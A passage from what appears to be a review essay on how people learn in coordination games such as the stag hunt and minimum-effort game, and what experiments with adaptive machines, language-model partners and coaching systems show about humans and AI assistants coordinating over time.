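The outcome therefore depends on whether people become more certain before the minimum falls, and in a large group the minimum nearly always falls first. Pairs are different because the player with the lower effort has good reason to raise it. Among the pairs who changed partners, players at the minimum raised their effort by an average of 1.1 steps and players above it lowered theirs by 1.0. These changes nearly cancel out, which fits the lack of any trend. Across the experiments, people usually moved only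 part of the way towards their best reply, so real players also learned somewhat slowly.

### What adaptive models leave out

Crawford's account leaves out the fixed pairs because an adaptive player only tries to predict the partner, and these players seemed to be trying to influence each other. Their first choices show little sign of this, though. Of the players with a fixed partner, 42% began at effort 7 and 26% at effort 1, compared with 37% and 23% of those who changed partners. Clark and Sefton found a much larger difference in their stag hunt, possibly because a player in the 1990 pairs who chose a high effort couldn't show it to a partner who chose a low one.

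Most of the fixed pairs that reached 7 must have got there after the first round. If partners chose independently, only about 18% of pairs would have started with both players at 7, but 86% reached it. An EWA player with δ at 0.5 would struggle to make that climb, because a player at effort 1 earns $0.70 and gives the $0.80 available one step up only half weight, or $0.40. To explain the climb, a model needs players who experiment deliberately, give forgone payoffs more weight, or think about how the partner will respond.

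Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, extended EWA in the last of these directions. Their model contains adaptive players, who learn as in EWA, and sophisticated players, who understand that others are learning. Sophisticated players who expect to meet the same partner again can use strategic teaching, which means working out how each possible action would change the partner's attractions and choosing with that in mind, even if the choice lowers their immediate payoff. If nobody is sophisticated, the model reduces to ordinary EWA.

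Suppose a teacher in the 1,000/800 stag hunt has hunted hare for a long time with a partner whose δ is 0.5. With the same parameters as before, the partner has a 2% chance of trying stag in any round. If the teacher now hunts stag for ten rounds in a row, the partner has a 38% chance of trying it at least once, or 75% if δ is 1. Ten rounds of failed teaching lose the teacher 8,000 points, and the pair would then need to hunt stag together for 40 rounds to make up the loss.

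Teaching is far easier at the start, because the partner has little experience to outweigh each new round. A partner with δ = 0.5 who begins undecided and hunts hare in the first round has a 70% chance of trying stag at least once in the next four rounds if the teacher keeps hunting stag. These figures depend on the chosen parameters, but the advantage of starting early doesn't, because in EWA it follows from the growth of N.

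Camerer and colleagues developed the teaching model to explain behavior such as reputation building. In this sense, a borrower teaches lenders by repaying early loans so that they will keep lending. But the borrower may plan to default at the end, so lenders have a reason to distrust the early repayments. Two partners who both prefer the stag equilibrium have no such conflict, so teaching should be easier for them. But hardly anyone in Gärtner and colleagues' groups reported trying to teach after the first round, perhaps because nobody could have seen the attempt.

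Learning models also need starting attractions, and the first round can determine all later play. Camerer and colleagues suggested predicting first choices with a model of how many steps ahead people think. Zero-step players choose at random, one-step players respond to zero-step players, and so on. The average was around one to two steps in two of their three datasets.

This suggestion works poorly for the stag hunt. Hare is risk-dominant in the 1,000/800 game, so in the model everyone who reasons at least one step hunts hare, and only half of the zero-step players hunt stag. With an average of one to two steps, the model predicts that 7 to 18% of people will start with stag. In the data that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled for this game, 41% did. Many people evidently start out more optimistic about their partners than the model implies.

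People can also become hopeful again when the game changes. When groups in the 1991 median-effort experiments switched from one version of the game to another, no group's median fell, and in three groups it rose from 4 to 7. Players who carried their old attractions into the new version would have kept choosing the old number. Crawford thought the switch helped people experiment at the same time, using the old outcome as a safe starting point for seeking something better.

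## Experiments with people and machine partners

Researchers can set and change a machine partner's learning rule, whereas they have to infer a person's from their choices. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) varied the machine's rule in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* and found that it largely determined which equilibrium the pair reached.

Participants moved a cursor from side to side while a bar on the screen showed their current cost, which they had to keep as small as possible. The cost depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and the participants couldn't see:

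human's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The human and the machine therefore had different objectives. The table shows the outcomes the theory predicts for different machine rules, with costs calculated from the two formulas. It also includes the human's own optimum for comparison.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
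| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads, machine follows | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other's responses | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Human's optimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine continually adjusted m at one of seven speeds to lower its own cost. Twenty people played 14 trials of 40 seconds each. At the slowest setting, m stayed at −0.2, and the best cursor position for the person was also −0.2. At the fastest, m matched the cursor position h almost instantly. Putting m = h into the human's cost gives 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. People's typical positions were statistically indistinguishable from the predicted values at both settings. Their cost was lower at the fastest setting than at the slowest, and the machine's cost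 was no higher.

The other two experiments each had 20 new participants, who played 20 trials of 20 seconds. The machine now followed a rule for responding to the cursor, which it revised after every two trials. In one experiment, it estimated how the person reacted to small changes in the rule and chose its best rule given that estimate. Play moved towards the third outcome in the table, which is better for the human, although the change in the positions themselves was not statistically significant.

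In the last experiment, the machine compared its own cost under two slightly different rules and moved towards the one that gave the lower cost. Its ideal rule is m = 5h/11. Under this rule, the terms 2h/15 and −22m/75 cancel, so the human's best choice is h = 0. This makes m zero as well, which is the machine's optimum. By the end, the machine's costs were not significantly above the lowest possible, although its rule still differed measurably from the ideal one.

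People responded well to each machine, but this didn't protect them from a machine with different goals. They were paid a fixed $2 and played for less than 15 minutes, so they had little reason to work out what the machine was doing. Someone who did might have resisted by accepting worse results for a while to change the machine's rule.

Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same effect of speed with 30 people in each version of a similar game. They also showed one group a map of forgone payoffs, which gave the cost of nearby cursor positions if the machine stayed where it was. This moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the human. People who saw only their current cost had to move the cursor to learn the cost of other positions, so they also learned how the machine responded. Attention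 to forgone payoffs can help a player follow a partner to a better equilibrium, but it can mislead a player whose partner is about to adapt.

### Reaching the human's optimum

A machine that shares the human's cost can help the human by running the same kind of experiment. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested a machine that was not given the cost and had to learn from the human's movements alone. In the simplest version, the shared cost was h²/2 + m²/2, which is lowest when the human's action h and the machine's action m are both zero. The person saw the cost as the size of a circle.

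Suppose the machine's first guess is that its own best action is 0.6. It learns in two trials:

1. The machine holds m at 0.6. The person shrinks the circle by moving to h = 0, and the machine records this as the human's part of the optimum.
2. The machine now moves with the cursor, so that m = 0.6 + h. Staying at h = 0 would cost 0.18, but moving to −0.3 brings m down to 0.3 and the cost to 0.09. The machine takes 0.3 as its new guess.

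Each repetition halves the error, as long as the person keeps finding the best reply. In theory, ten repetitions would reduce an error of 0.6 to below 0.001. The person is only trying to shrink the circle, but in effect moves the machine towards the optimum.

Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting points. The machine's initial estimate of the pair's best actions was always off by 0.65, on a scale where the cursor ran from −1 to 1. Another 60 people played three other versions, in which the human, the machine or both controlled two numbers, with starting estimates off by up to 0.65. Trials lasted 10 seconds, or 25 when people moved the cursor in two dimensions. The machine's estimates converged on the optimum in all four versions, and closely followed simulations of a person who always finds the best reply.

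Isa and colleagues say a key limitation is that they told people what to minimize. Someone walking in a powered exoskeleton has their own things to minimize, such as energy use, and may respond to them less precisely. The researchers also excluded people who repeatedly failed a simple version of the task and left general conditions for convergence to later work.

The shared cost also had only one equilibrium, so the pair couldn't settle on a bad one. A stag hunt would be a harder test, because a person's best reply to a machine that hunts hare is to hunt hare. The experiment shows that people can guide a machine to a good outcome when every small step toward it brings an immediate benefit.

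### Repeated games with a conflict of interest

Until about a decade ago, most learning algorithms were too slow for this kind of experiment, and some needed thousands of rounds to learn simple games. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) tested a faster one, S++, in *Learning in Repeated Games*. It chooses among ready-made strategies, some that try to lead the partner and some that follow, and drops those that look unpromising.

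Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students and postdocs, played four games of at least 50 rounds with each type of partner, without knowing whether the partner was a person or a program. In all four games, the players had partly opposed interests. In one, for example, two players would each average a third of a point per round if they chose at random, but half a point if they took turns winning.

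The algorithm S++ did about as well with people as people did with each other, while an older algorithm did worse. This was a modest standard, because human pairs often missed compromises that would have benefited both, and their earnings didn't consistently rise with practice. Fixed pairs in the minimum-effort game were much more successful, probably because neither player had to give up a preferred outcome.

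*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which a machine's pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, to about the level of human pairs. Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which could hold a conversation, as a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They told participants when their partner was an AI.

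Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants played seven games, each with a new human partner or a new copy of the AI with no memory of earlier games.

Two possible plans are to always defect, or to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If both players follow the cooperative plan, each expects 150 points, and if both always defect, each expects 85. If only one always defects, that player expects 105 points and the other expects 68. With these payoffs, the choice between the plans is a stag hunt, and the cooperative plan is better unless the partner is more than about 73% likely to defect from the start.

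| Partner and chat | People | Both cooperated | Participant cooperated | Both, first three games | Both, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45.3% | 48.9% | 34.3% | 52.2% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | 81.2% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% | 76.3% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

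Without chat, the AI almost always cooperated in the first round, but only 50 to 65% of participants did. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 99.6% of games. Defecting first rarely improved a participant's total score. It gained 7 points once, but the AI punished defectors for 2.4 rounds on average, and each later round of mutual defection lost 13 points compared with mutual cooperation.

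People who defected may have doubted that the AI would cooperate, or they may have been willing to take advantage of it. The experiment didn't measure their expectations. Doubt would be a coordination problem, but people who were exploiting the AI would be unwilling to cooperate even if they expected it to. Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier experiment by Karpus and colleagues, in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person but still cooperated with it less, and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Those games had a single round and no chat, which makes exploitation safer. In the repeated game, either explanation could account for much of the defection.

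A single conversation of up to three minutes largely solved both problems. Chatting again before every round added almost nothing, perhaps because the AI did what it had said it would, which left little to renegotiate. Participants also kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

The comparison with human partners is less clear than the gap between 83.2% and 69.0% suggests. These figures count rounds in which both players cooperated, so they also depend on the partner's behavior. Participants' own cooperation was only 8.4 percentage points higher with the AI (p = 0.051). In the last three games it was 3 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People also had 120 seconds for each chat with the AI, partly to allow for its delays, but only 40 seconds with each other. The sessions without chat and those with human partners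 took place at a different university from the sessions with AI chat, although Anwar and Georgalos consider the two student populations similar.

People may also follow different strategies with a machine than with a person. When they could chat before every round, about 40% appeared to copy a human partner's last move, but none appeared to copy the AI's. Instead, about 40% appeared to cooperate with the AI unconditionally. But these two strategies differ only after someone has defected, and just 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection. The difference in how people treat human and AI partners might shrink if the AI were less reliable.

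In larger groups, people may hardly respond to whether a partner is described as a person or an AI. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a program and told them it was either a person or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and could contribute any number to a shared fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members, so each token contributed returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor.

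The label changed average contributions by less than 5 tokens, if at all. The 236 participants mainly responded to how much the group had given in the previous round. But they saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the supposed AI had done. This makes the result hard to extend to a person who works with one assistant and can see everything it does.

### Deciding who goes first

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a coordination problem that lasts seconds and leaves no time to talk. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle as both approached a crossing. Each started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50 points. If they collided, both lost all their points, and the vehicle's player lost a further 100 and the pedestrian's player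 a further 150. Either player can give way, so the pair has two good outcomes, but each player would prefer to go first.

The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful crossings in 3,456 encounters between people. In the successful ones, it became clear early who would go first, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually had priority. They wrote these patterns into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to imitate its decisions.

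Twenty-four new participants then played 72 trials each with four such networks, trained on the model's decisions under different instructions. Pairs that included the network trained with the social norms scored nearly four times as many points as pairs with a network trained on a plain description of the task, and 43% more than pairs of people had. The human partners averaged 68 points with this network, more than with any other.

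However, most of the improvement over human pairs didn't require the norms. One of the other networks came from a model told to prioritize avoiding collisions over crossing first. The norm-trained network's pairs outscored this cautious network's pairs by only 12%, so the cautious pairs still outscored human pairs by about 28%. Collisions lower scores so much in this game that avoiding them is enough to do well.

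The experiment tested whether people could coordinate with a machine immediately. Each person was paired with each network in only 18 trials, which gave them little chance to learn its habits, and they thought some of their partners were human. A machine that follows existing conventions is especially useful here, because people already know what to expect. Following conventions may matter less when someone works with the same assistant every day and has time to learn its habits.

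Copying successful people was a poor substitute for explicit norms. When the networks played each other, a network trained only on the best human crossings did worse than one trained on all of them. Yang and colleagues think the first network never learned to recover when an encounter started badly. An assistant trained on recordings of well-practised partners might have the same weakness with a new user.

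### Stag hunts, minimum-effort games and shared names

There is little direct evidence on how people and AI systems play stag hunts and minimum-effort games together, because studies that put language models into these games often include no people. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), a language model took the human's place in a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) used a minimum-effort game with ten language-model players, in which each step of effort cost half of what it could bring in, as in the 1990 experiment. Such games show how models play with each other, but the outcome with a human partner also depends on what the person expects of the model.

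The cursor experiments suggest that a machine could help in a stag hunt by always copying the person's previous choice. A person who understood this rule would face almost no strategic uncertainty. In the 1,000/800 game, they could leave the hare equilibrium by hunting stag alone for one round, and the machine would then hunt stag for as long as they kept doing so. But a person who didn't know the rule might give up after the first failed round, just as the machine was about to switch to stag.

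*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) included human partners in some of its two-action games. The models, which included GPT-4, did well in games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that required coordination. A model coordinated better with people when it was prompted to predict its partner's choice before making its own. Yang and colleagues used a similar prompt for one of their four networks, and its pairs scored about 5% less than human pairs.

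The closest recent test of a fixed pair with fully shared interests is a naming game. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) showed both partners the same ten abstract figures. In each of 50 rounds, one partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, then both saw whether the choice was right. The partners took turns describing, and each figure came up once every ten rounds. The researchers didn't tell people what kind of partner they had, but 83% of those paired with the AI, GPT-5, guessed correctly.

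| Pair | Correct in rounds 1–10 | Correct in rounds 41–50 | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and AI | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two AIs | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The mixed pairs improved about as steadily as the human ones, but after 50 rounds they were still less accurate than human pairs had been in the first ten. People and the AI could each build a code with their own kind, so neither was simply bad at the task. People mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater", while the AI described arrangements of triangles and squares. People often proposed short names that the AI didn't adopt. When the AI described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse the words of the last description if they had worked than if they had failed.

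Human players in signaling games usually repeat what has just worked, and a good precedent helps little if one partner lacks that habit. Jones and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a second prompt that told the AI to use comparisons, keep descriptions short and shorten them over time. The AI's descriptions became about as short as people's, and it reused successful ones more often. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. The remaining gap suggests that people and the AI interpret the figures differently, and that no change of style can fully fix this.

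Training may work better than prompting. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained models to be understood and to keep messages short. Those models formed conventions with human listeners, although only the models gave descriptions. In the naming game, GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, and newer models may do better. The naming game result still shows that a capable AI and a willing person can fall well short of a good shared code, even with the same partner, shared interests and feedback after every round.

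### Whether experience with an assistant helps

Two of these experiments give some evidence that people improve with practice. In the prisoner's dilemma without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The AI started afresh in every game, so the change must have come from the participants. They had probably learned that this kind of partner opens by cooperating and punishes defection. Even in the last three games, though, nearly half of the rounds left at least one player worse off than mutual cooperation would have.

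In the naming game, accuracy in human-AI pairs rose by about 16 percentage points. The AI could read the whole history of the game and was adapting too, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each partner.

How much people learn can also depend on how the assistant helps. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI coach for racing a simulated drone. The coach blended an expert's commands with the learner's and varied the expert's share from moment to moment. Learners wanted to fly well immediately, but the designers trained the coach to improve how well learners could fly without it, so it sometimes gave less help and let them fail.

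In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of this coaching cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The same 40 minutes produced very different amounts of learning, so time spent with an assistant is a poor measure of useful experience. But the study measured flying skill, and people who become better pilots don't necessarily get better at working with an assistant.

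Records from assistants in everyday use could cover months instead of minutes, but they have a selection problem. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Half of them succeed in 80% of their tasks and the other half in 40%, so the average is 60%. If three quarters of the less successful half then give up and everyone else continues, the average among the remaining users is 72%. Experienced users would look better than beginners even though nobody had learned anything. Companies also update their assistants, so a person's results may improve because the assistant has become better.

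To separate these effects, researchers need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, and compare them with newcomers who use the same version of the assistant for similar tasks. Even then, people may learn to bring the assistant only the tasks it does well. That is useful to learn and would raise their success rate, but the two would be no better at the tasks they used to fail.

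Short experiments avoid some of this by assigning people to partners and tasks, although they can lose participants too. In the first naming experiment, 59 of the 168 people recruited didn't finish, some because their partner had disconnected. If people in struggling pairs were more likely to leave, the remaining pairs would look more successful than a typical pair. Most of these studies also lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about whether a person and an assistant find better ways of working together over months of use.

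## What happens to assistance when the human learns as people do

The following invented game shows how a human and an assistant with the same rewards can get stuck in a bad habit. Its numbers don't come from any experiment.

A person sends reports to an assistant. Half of the reports need proofreading and half need restructuring, and only the person knows which. The person can send a report plain or spend time highlighting the passages that belong elsewhere. The assistant then either proofreads the report, which is its default, or restructures it. Both receive the same reward, shown in the table.

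| What the report needs | Plain, proofread | Highlighted, proofread | Plain, restructured | Highlighted, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Restructuring | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The best joint policy is to highlight only the reports that need restructuring, and to restructure only the highlighted ones. This earns (0.8 + 1)/2, or 0.9 per round on average. But the person may never highlight while the assistant always proofreads, which earns (0.8 + 0.4)/2, or 0.6. This is also an equilibrium, because restructuring a plain report earns nothing and highlighting a report for an assistant that always proofreads loses 0.2.

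Suppose a report needs restructuring, and the person thinks the assistant will restructure a highlighted report with probability q. Highlighting is the better choice when

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.2 > 0.4

which simplifies to q > 0.25. This hurdle is much lower than the 0.8 of the 1,000/800 stag hunt, but the pair gets less evidence. In a stag hunt where players see each other's choices, someone who hunts hare still learns whether the partner tried stag. A person who never highlights can't see how the assistant would have responded, and the assistant never discovers that restructuring a highlighted report earns 1.

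### Giving up too early

Suppose the assistant usually proofreads highlighted reports but restructures one in ten to see what happens. Once it has earned a payoff of 1 this way, it restructures every highlighted report. The person starts with q at 50% and gives this guess as much weight as two rounds of experience, so after n failures q is 1/(2 + n). It falls to 33% after one failure and 25% after two, which is too low to justify highlighting. The chance that the assistant tries restructuring in the first two highlighted reports is only 19%. If it doesn't, the person stops highlighting and neither learns anything more.

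This person has responded sensibly to the evidence, as a purely adaptive learner would. A patient teacher would also consider future rounds. Each failed attempt loses 0.2 points compared with sending the report plain, and each success gains 0.6, so two successes make up for six failures. Over 100 rounds, about 50 reports need restructuring. If six attempts fail and the assistant then learns, the failures lose 1.2 points and the other 44 reports gain 26.4. Even a 5% chance of this would make the six attempts worthwhile. The assistant described above has a 47% chance of trying restructuring within six attempts and an 88% chance within twenty.

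The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues does not rule out the bad habit. 63% of 0.9 is about 0.57, so a pair that stays at 0.6 forever satisfies the guarantee while earning a third less than it could.

A human who planned for both players could do better than the guarantee in such a small game. They could compare all 16 joint policies, choose the one worth 0.9 and keep highlighting however often the assistant proofread. The assistant in the theorem needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives, so the human has to make the plan and stick to it.

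### How people compare with the human in the theorems

The table compares the six things that the theorems ask of the human with the closest experimental evidence.

| What the human has to do | Closest evidence | Do people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for both players and take full account of forgone payoffs | Most fixed pairs with a payoff table reached effort 7, but the usual estimates give forgone payoffs about half weight | Partly |
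| Not adjust the plan to what the assistant has been doing | In Copenhagen, most players above their group's lowest effort then cut their own | Mostly not |
| Change the plan rarely | 93% of pairs that hunted stag together did so again, but only 51% of lone stag hunters tried again | After success, but often not after failure |
| Tolerate early losses | 60% of people with a fixed partner opened with stag, compared with 30% of those who changed partners | Partly |
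| Know what they want in every round, whatever happened before | Experimenters told most players their payoffs | Untested |
| Agree on a code beforehand and give up rounds to use it | Only 28 of 57 pairs built a complete code of their own in 60 rounds | Untested |

The second and fourth rows matter most in the editing game, because a person who takes early failures as evidence against highlighting will stop too soon. People may persist longer with an assistant than they did in the experiments. In the experiment with the lone stag hunters, players saw only their own earnings, so a partner who hunted hare couldn't learn from the other player's attempt to hunt stag. Someone who knows that an assistant is still learning has a better reason to continue, but those experiments can't show how much longer they would.

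People's tendency to repeat what works doesn't help here, because sending every report plain always earns something, either 0.8 or 0.4, and the person gets no sign that they could do better. In the signaling games, by contrast, players saw when a guess was wrong and knew they needed a better code.

There is also little long-term evidence. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works on the subject. Only seven studied people and AI systems adapting to each other, and only 11 observed more than one episode. They aimed to cover the range of methods rather than every study, so these proportions are only a rough guide to the field.

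### When the assistant is wrong about the human

An assistant can wrongly expect a human to teach, or fail to expect teaching that does happen. Milli and Dragan proved that the first mistake is at least as harmful as the second in any game with shared rewards. The editing game seems to contradict them, because the second mistake is worse there. An assistant that is ready to restructure highlighted reports earns 0.6 with a person who never highlights, the most any assistant can earn with that person. An assistant that always proofreads earns only 0.5 with a person who highlights every report that needs restructuring.

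The proof still holds, because it defines a teaching human as one who does at least as well with a literal robot as a human who doesn't teach would. Someone whose highlights have no effect does worse, so they don't count as teaching. The proof therefore doesn't cover the failed attempts to teach that people make while learning how an assistant responds.

Milli and Dragan's data give a better reason for caution. Their model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. In a simulated population where 70% taught, the robot that expected teaching identified the rewards correctly 90% of the time, and the literal robot was hardly affected. But the robot that expected teaching did much worse with real people, so those people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

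A model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily solve this, because the robot has to infer goals from actions. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals and three actions. One action always means the first goal, another always means the second, and the third is ambiguous. In their data, one person with the first goal and two with the second took the ambiguous action.

One model predicts the frequency of every action exactly, but leads the robot to consider both goals equally likely after it sees the ambiguous action. The other overestimates how often people with the second goal take this action, and leads the robot to give that goal the correct probability of two thirds. The less accurate model leads to better inference because the robot wrongly assumed that the two goals were equally common, and the model's error happens to cancel that mistake. With the right starting assumption,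 the robot would have inferred the goals just as well using the accurate model.

Prediction is more directly useful when everyone already knows the goal. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people in Overcooked, a game where two players share a kitchen and deliver soup. One agent predicted its partner's behavior and chose its own actions accordingly. If the person is about to deliver a soup, for example, the agent can prepare onions for the next one. This agent had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, ahead of two versions without the full method.

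It is harder to infer what people want while they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards. Suppose the observer knows only that, over time, the learner's average reward approaches that of the best fixed choice. The observer can do nearly as well by assuming that the learner's last action was the best one, but no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much each action is worth.

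In the editing game, if the assistant always proofreads, the person's best choice is to send every report plain. An observer could work this out, but not that restructuring would be worth 1. An assistant could therefore mistake a habit it helped create for a preference.

An observer can learn more from some learners than from others. Suppose people keep making mistakes, but make worse ones less often, and their estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an observer who knows how error-prone such people are can learn the relative value of actions from how often people choose each one. The proof does not establish whether real users' mistakes follow this pattern.

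### Exploring and leading

The assistant in the editing game can't learn anything by restructuring plain reports, because that always earns 0. It has to experiment when the person highlights something, and it may get only two chances before the person gives up. If it restructures each of those two reports with probability 50% instead of 10%, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 19% to 75%.

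The assistant could also treat any unfamiliar signal as a request for something other than the default, in which case the first attempt succeeds. If a share r of highlighted reports need restructuring, restructuring them earns r on average and proofreading earns 0.6 − 0.4r, so restructuring is better when r is above 3/7, or about 43%. People have no good reason to highlight a report that only needs proofreading, so an assistant that knew the payoffs could reasonably assume that r is above this threshold.

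Another option is for the assistant to go first by proposing a change. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who may reject a good proposal because it is too much work to check. Their formula is

chance of accepting = σ(κ × (improvement − ρ × difficulty))

where σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero. Difficulty grows with the size of the change, ρ is how much difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how decisively they respond.

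The proposals that reveal the most about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. A tiny change is easy for everyone to check and a huge one is too much for anyone, so the user's response to either gives little information about ρ. In one of the paper's examples, a change of size t brings an improvement of t and has a difficulty of t², with ρ at 0.5 and κ at 1. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the most informative size is about 3, which the user would accept 17% of the time.

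In simulations, an assistant that considered what it would learn from each response did better than simpler ones when checking proposals was the main obstacle. But the simulated users judged every proposal by the same rule, however many bad ones they had seen. After several bad proposals, a real person might learn to stop reading them, just as the person in the editing game learns to stop highlighting.

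Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, ask how much early loss an assistant should accept. In their model, an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor uses them to predict a patient's risk. The doctor greatly overestimates the importance of the most informative of three tests, but learns its true importance after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the doctor's average squared error is 0.2525 for the first patient and 0 afterwards. If it withholds that test, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one.

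It is therefore better to leave the test out if there are only one or two patients, and to teach the doctor to use it if there are three or more. If the series of patients is endless and each counts δ times as much as the one before, teaching is better when δ is above 0.64. Noti and colleagues proved more generally that the algorithm chooses more informative tests when δ is higher or when the doctor learns more efficiently. When δ is low, the algorithm can keep a person at their current level indefinitely.

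Most of their results assume that the algorithm knows what the doctor believes and how fast the doctor learns. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) tested a related policy in simulations where the algorithm had somewhat inaccurate information, and it still performed well. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used a single example with two pieces of information, and the errors concerned only how these were related and how people fill in what they can't see. Wang and colleagues handled the same uncertainty differently when they trained their drone-racing coach, giving each simulated learner different chances of improving after a success or a failure so that the coach would not depend on one model of how people learn.

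The doctor also runs whatever tests the algorithm recommends. An assistant that can only respond to highlights can't make the person try anything, so it has to persuade them.

### Announcing the policy

The assistant could tell the person that it will restructure highlighted reports. If they believe it, q rises to nearly 100% and they don't need to risk any failures. The assistant gains nothing from misleading them, because it receives the same reward they do.

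The prisoner's dilemma experiment of Anwar and Georgalos is the best evidence that this can work. The AI followed the rules it stated, and a conversation before play raised people's cooperation from the first round of each game, so the conversation did more than help people learn faster from experience. When participants could talk only before the game began, about one in five of their statements set out a rule for it, compared with about 3% when they could talk before every round.

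But some announcements are much more useful than others. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an agent told its human teammate which subtask it was working on. Participants wanted to know what it would do next and to see it respond to them. The agent could do neither, because it chose its actions one step at a time and treated the person as part of its environment. In the editing game, "I am proofreading" would be just as unhelpful, because the person needs to know what would happen if they highlighted something.

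An announcement also restricts an assistant that is still learning. If the assistant later finds a better response and changes its policy without warning, the person's knowledge is out of date and they have less reason to believe the next announcement. Larger games also need more rules, so a person with ten possible actions may have to remember ten responses.

### Making failed signals cheap

A preview or an undo button could reduce what the person loses when the assistant misunderstands. Suppose the person lost 0.05 instead of 0.2 when a highlight failed. Highlighting would then be worthwhile whenever q was above about 8%, and the person described earlier would give up after 11 failures instead of two. The chance that the assistant had tried restructuring by then would be 69% instead of 19%, even if it still experimented only one time in ten.

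Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved their result about reaching an optimal equilibrium for games in which the pair loses nothing by teaching if the robot understands. Highlighting already meets that condition in the editing game, because the pair can't earn more than 1 in any other way when a report needs restructuring. The person gives up because of what they lose when the assistant doesn't understand, so that is the loss to reduce for someone who is still learning.

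Signals can also become less clear when they take little effort to send. If highlighting takes almost no effort, people may do it for other reasons, such as marking passages to check later. The assistant would then see more highlighted reports that only need proofreading. Similarly, in De Jaegher and colleagues' experiment, more pairs used the message for the common state when sending it was free.

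### Conventions learned from other users

An assistant could also restructure highlighted reports from the start because earlier users wanted that. The new user still has to highlight, though someone who has used a similar assistant may already expect it to work. If the new user highlights a passage to mean "leave this alone", the learned convention will do harm.

Experienced players of Hanabi have partly solved this problem by writing their conventions down. In this cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, so they depend on a few coded hints. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used games by people who followed one such set of conventions to build simulated human partners for testing AI players. The simulated players mostly followed the conventions too. Most of their failures came from confusing which convention applied, a mistake people also make,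 so sharing conventions doesn't remove all doubt about what a signal means.

Written conventions are useful because a newcomer can read them and an assistant can refer to them. Most people's working habits are not written down, and an assistant that infers them from other users can't easily tell which ones a new user shares.

### Can people just say what they want?

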